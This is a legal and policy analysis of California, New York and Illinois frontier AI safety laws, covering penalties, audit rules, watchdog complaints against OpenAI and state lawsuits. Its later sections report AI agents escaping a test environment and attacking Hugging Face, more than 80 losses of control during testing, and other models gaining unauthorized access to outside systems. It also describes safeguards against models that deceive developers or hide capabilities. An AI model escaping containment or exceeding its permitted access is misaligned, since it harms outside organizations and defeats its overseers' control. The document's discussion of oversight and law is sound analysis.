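An employee who wins a retaliation case in California can recover attorney's fees, according to the California Legislature's digest of SB 53. That makes it easier for a dismissed engineer to find a lawyer. Contractors don't have this protection, even though developers often hire outside specialists to test their models, and those specialists may be the first to see a problem. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors among the late changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

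### Whether the penalties deter

California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and New York caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large frontier developer, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue and $3 million is 0.6%. For a company with $5 billion, they are 0.02% and 0.06%.

The economist Gary Becker proposed a simple model of deterrence in 1968. A company that cares only about money breaks a rule if its gain, G, is larger than the probability of a penalty, p, multiplied by the size of the penalty, F:

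G > p × F

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue has promised a safety test that would delay a new model by one week. The company takes in about $96 million a week and expects the new model to bring in a tenth of that, so skipping the test is worth up to $9.6 million in earlier sales. If the attorney general has a one in four chance of proving the violation, the expected penalty is 0.25 × $1 million = $250,000. The company would skip the test even if it were certain to pay the full $1 million.

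These numbers are invented, and they exaggerate the gain because revenue is not profit and some customers would still buy a week later. But the gain is 38 times the expected penalty, so a more careful estimate would probably lead to the same conclusion.

The maximum penalties are too small to make companies keep expensive promises, but they look large enough to make them publish the required documents. The highest published estimate for complying with an early version of the RAISE Act was 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly $1.1 million at a high hourly rate. A developer that published nothing would commit several violations and could easily owe more in penalties than it had saved.

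The European Union's AI Act instead caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $150 million, which would change the answer in the example if the chance of a penalty stayed at one in four.

A developer found to have broken its safety commitments risks more than a fine. Business customers and investors may care about the finding, and an injured person could use it in a negligence case. An injunction can also force compliance where a small fine would not, because a company that disobeys a court order is in contempt and faces further penalties until it obeys. However, the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for monetary penalties, so an attorney general who wants an injunction has to find the authority in another law.

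Detecting violations is a harder problem than the size of the fine. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance, and expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The law's first eleven months have mostly matched that prediction. Both public complaints under SB 53 came from a small nonprofit that compared OpenAI's promises with its published reports.

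### The complaints that OpenAI broke its own framework

The nonprofit is the Midas Project, which describes itself as a watchdog over the AI industry. Its February 2026 complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had just released. Sam Altman said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal system for classifying dangerous capabilities.

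*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had apparently released the model without them. If so, the company departed from its framework, which SB 53 forbids.

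OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, whose wording it called "ambiguous", and pointed to the safety report it had published with the model. According to that report, the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and internal expert judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous tasks. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

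OpenAI's position has weaknesses. SB 53 lets a company make substantive changes to its framework by publishing a new version with a justification. OpenAI instead explained what the framework's rule meant in the safety report for the model that the rule might have held back. Courts usually interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a judge might well treat a safety framework the same way. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would not obviously help either, because it applies to misleading statements, not to departures from a framework.

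Still, the complaint did not prove a violation. Its claim depended on whether one condition in a technical document was contingent on another, and a judge could find OpenAI's reading reasonable. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The September complaint is simpler. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the state laws. In it, the company promised to assess each new model in four categories and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and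 Nolan, 2026), the published reports on these models did not mention any tiers.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. But the Midas Project noted that the older framework, unlike the newer document, does not assess loss of control.

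OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. That would answer part of the complaint, but SB 53 also requires a large developer's transparency report to summarize the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. A report with no result for loss of control would be hard to reconcile with that duty. On the public record, the September complaint is therefore the stronger of the two.

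The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. It would be $3 million if each of the three releases counted as one violation, and $12 million if each release counted as four, one for each missing tier. Leaving out harmful manipulation, which is outside the state's definition of catastrophic risk, would reduce the $12 million to $9 million. As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have sued over either complaint.

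Both disputes also show that SB 53 made OpenAI's promises binding and that outsiders could check some of them from public documents. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the February case "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to choose its own plan, be honest about it and follow it. Outsiders still cannot see test results that the company has not published.

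### The Illinois audit

From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of whether large frontier developers have complied with the state's act and their own frameworks. The auditors do not have to assess whether the developers' models are safe.

TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. The two complaints against OpenAI are a useful test of that objection.

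In the September dispute, an auditor would mostly have to establish facts, such as whether OpenAI assigned a risk tier for loss of control before it released GPT-6 Astra. An auditor with access to the company's unredacted records could answer that within a day or so, and two competent auditors should agree. The February dispute would be much harder, because the auditor would have to decide what an ambiguous sentence meant, and perhaps also whether indirect tests were good enough to show that a model lacked long-range autonomy. Experts disagreed about both, so TechNet's description fits that case well.

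The objection therefore applies to some audit findings but not to many others. How often auditors have to use their judgment will depend largely on how clearly companies write their frameworks. Developers can make audits less subjective by making specific promises, although these are easier to break. If a commitment is too vague to check, an auditor could at least report that, which would be useful to the public.

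The lack of standards is a real difficulty, but it is a weaker reason to delay audits because standards do not always come first. In 1933, Congress required companies selling shares to the public to have independent accountants certify their financial statements, but the accounting profession issued its first formal auditing standards only in 1939. But the same history also gives TechNet some support, because early audits without good standards can give false comfort, and early AI audits may do the same. The accounting profession acted after a scandal at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company that had reported roughly $19 million in nonexistent assets. Its auditors had approved the accounts without checking the warehouses.

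Finding qualified auditors may be harder than writing standards. The Illinois limits on financial ties and fees protect auditors' independence, but they do not increase the number of people who can both audit a company and judge a test for biological risk. Accounting firms have the first skill and specialist evaluation groups have the second, but some of those groups already test models for the companies they would audit. As in finance, the company also chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

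The rule that lets a company forbid its auditor to take notes protects trade secrets, but it may make auditing harder than necessary. An auditor without notes will struggle to compare one year's test records with the next.

The 2028 start gives companies and auditors almost eighteen months after Pritzker signed the law. That is enough time to agree on basic procedures, such as which records a developer has to keep, but probably not to establish an auditing profession. The first audits are likely to be reliable on whether a company did what it promised, but much less reliable on whether its technical judgments were sound.

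New York did not keep an audit requirement. The amended RAISE Act only requires a large developer to describe its use of outside evaluators, so a company that used none could comply by saying so. The state's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, but requiring companies to hire an auditor would go well beyond reporting, and a court would probably want clearer statutory authority for it.

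### Why a large cyberattack was not a reportable incident

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was the best-known loss of control over an AI system so far. SB 53 was in force at the time and plainly covers OpenAI, but according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

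The statutory definition explains why:

| Type of critical safety incident | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights, causing death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk that materializes | No, it caused neither mass casualties nor more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this | Arguable |

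Only the last row is open to serious argument. The agents were taking part in a test of hacking ability, which is not necessarily a test designed to provoke deception of the developer, so an official could have decided either way.

Lawmakers created this gap late in the process. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that amendments narrowed some types of incident to those that result in harm. These were presumably access to model weights and loss of control, the two types that now require an injury. The vetoed SB 1047 did not require an injury. It covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. The Hugging Face attack would have had a good chance of meeting that definition. Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

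Newsom's spokesperson Tara Gallegos told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Mission Local reported that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems, and that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

Experts who favor SB 53's general design agree that it needs better information about incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe it as a way to collect evidence for later policy. They call it a critical first step but conclude that California still has to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents to the government. Their criticism is more convincing because they like the law. The lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped write the report of Newsom's working group, where the "trust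 but verify" approach began. Some people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie study have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

In August, OpenAI itself asked for a stronger law, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The company suggested requiring developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*. Both suggestions address weaknesses that the attack exposed, but neither would by itself make such an attack reportable, because a company could detect an incident and still have no duty to tell the state.

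Under SB 53, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential risk summaries that cover internal testing. But these summaries describe what a company has assessed, so they may not mention a danger it overlooked. The state's first anonymized summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, so the public does not yet know how many incidents, if any, developers have reported under the law.

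### California's suit against OpenAI

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating the attack, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena. His department said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

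The state's main allegation is that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI removed protections from its experimental models, tested them in an environment they could escape, and then missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had got out. The state adds that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and cites similar incidents discovered later, including access to foreign government databases and to OpenAI's own internal systems.

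The other allegation is that OpenAI deceived customers and the public. The company had assured them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI did not follow its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that one of these policies was the continuous monitoring described in the Preparedness Framework.

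According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of "a few dozen" messages to outsiders about selected incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the accusation that OpenAI withheld the "full universe" of incidents it knew about.

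The two figures differ widely, but they measure different things. One message could describe several incidents, or several messages could describe one. The number also does not distinguish a loss of control that was a brief, harmless escape from one that was a serious attack. This uncertainty is a reason for the state to demand the details. If more than 80 such events happened at one company and SB 53 required it to report few or none of them, the law's definition of an incident excludes most of the evidence the law was meant to collect.

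OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide standards.

This is partly true, since the incidents at Anthropic and Meta show that OpenAI was not alone. Johnson adds that METR, an independent evaluator, has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions to the model, to restrain models during testing. But a common practice can still be careless, and the reply does not address the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI itself told its customers.

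### Unfair competition and public nuisance

The complaint's caption cites two statutes, but not SB 53. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is a section of the Civil Code of 1872 that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean air or safe streets.

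The state could still use SB 53 in the case, despite the caption. Under the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law, a plaintiff can base a claim on a breach of almost any other law, so the state could argue that a breach of SB 53 was also an unlawful business practice. The claims it has put first do not require that argument, because a practice can be unfair or misleading even if it breaks no AI law.

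Bonta had good reasons to choose the older laws. The state had already said that the attack was not reportable under SB 53, which removed the most obvious claim. A claim that OpenAI departed from its framework would have led to a dispute over which framework counts. The monitoring promise that Headwaters Wire describes is in the Preparedness Framework, but by July OpenAI had published a different document to comply with the state laws. The Unfair Competition Law avoids that question because it covers misleading statements in any document.

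The older laws also offer more remedies. The state can ask for an injunction and abatement, an order to remove the danger. It is also seeking civil penalties and, according to Headwaters Wire, the surrender of profits. Barmann describes the suit as seeking damages, but the complaint's title does not mention them.

The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, which sounds trivial next to SB 53's $1 million. The total depends on the number of violations. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control once against each of the two companies, the maximum would be:

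80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If a court instead counted each misleading statement that reached a customer, the total penalty could be far larger. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for the misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of violations of this law and a related one on advertising, and had set the penalty at $1,250 for each. OpenAI has many more customers than a maker of surgical implants, so the deception claim could cost it much more than SB 53 would, if the state can prove that the statements were likely to mislead people.

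The nuisance claim is less predictable. California courts have accepted some ambitious ones. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it knowing it was dangerous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. But Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to treat opioid marketing as a public nuisance. OpenAI could argue that its agents attacked particular organizations and did not interfere with a right that everyone shares. The state's best answer is that the same lack of control threatens any computer connected to the internet. The state also has an advantage over plaintiffs in the gun and opioid cases, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and no third party stood between the company and the harm.

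Other states have used general law against OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Altman over ChatGPT on 1 June under its consumer protection law and several other legal theories, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). In August, a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird wrote to the company about the Hugging Face attack (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In the letter, as quoted by City & State PA (2026), the states said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy statutes. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General subpoenaed the company (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

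Florida, Iowa and Alabama have no frontier AI law and did not need one to act. This complicates the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. The three frontier laws are nearly identical, while every state has its own consumer protection law, with its own penalties, which its attorney general can use after an incident. A developer that got SB 53 struck down would still be exposed to all of the consumer protection laws. Federal preemption might not help it either, since both the White House framework of March 2026 and the June House draft would have let states keep their general laws.

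Suits under general law come only after something has gone wrong, and they leave judges to decide what safe testing requires. Developers who opposed SB 1047 because a court might second-guess their precautions now face similar review under much older and vaguer statutes.

### Private suits to halt development

Four days before Bonta sued, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups had filed a more far-reaching suit. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to stop them from developing more advanced models, warning of catastrophic risks.

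Unlike an attorney general, a private group has to show standing, meaning a sufficient injury of its own. In federal court, a plaintiff who fears future harm must show that the harm is "certainly impending", as the Supreme Court put it in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), or at least that the risk is substantial. A catastrophe that would affect everyone, at an unknown time and by an unknown route, does not fit these tests well.

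California's courts have their own limits on who can sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property. They can sue over a public nuisance only if it caused them a special injury, different from what the public suffered. Hugging Face and some people who say a chatbot harmed a family member could probably meet both requirements. A group worried about a future model would find it much harder.

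Proof would be difficult even for a plaintiff with standing. To get a preliminary injunction in federal court, a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. Experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe, and a judge has no good way to decide between them. The groups have more evidence than they would have had a year earlier, including the July attack and warnings from the industry itself. The California complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Such statements help show that the danger is real, but they do not establish how likely it is or that any one of the five companies would cause it.

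The defendants could also argue that an order against five companies would not remove the danger, because it would not bind their competitors, including those in China. The closest precedent may be *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), in which several states, New York City and three land trusts asked the courts to limit the greenhouse gas emissions of five power companies. The Supreme Court refused because Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency, and it said an expert agency was better equipped for it than individual judges. Congress has not given any agency a similar job for frontier AI, so the companies cannot rely on the main holding, but a judge might still share the Court's doubts about regulating an industry by injunction.

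The suit therefore seems unlikely to stop the development of new models. But if a court allowed part of it to continue, the groups could demand internal documents about testing and incidents. The frontier laws give private plaintiffs no right to such documents, and according to Bonta, even a state attorney general has had trouble getting them from OpenAI.
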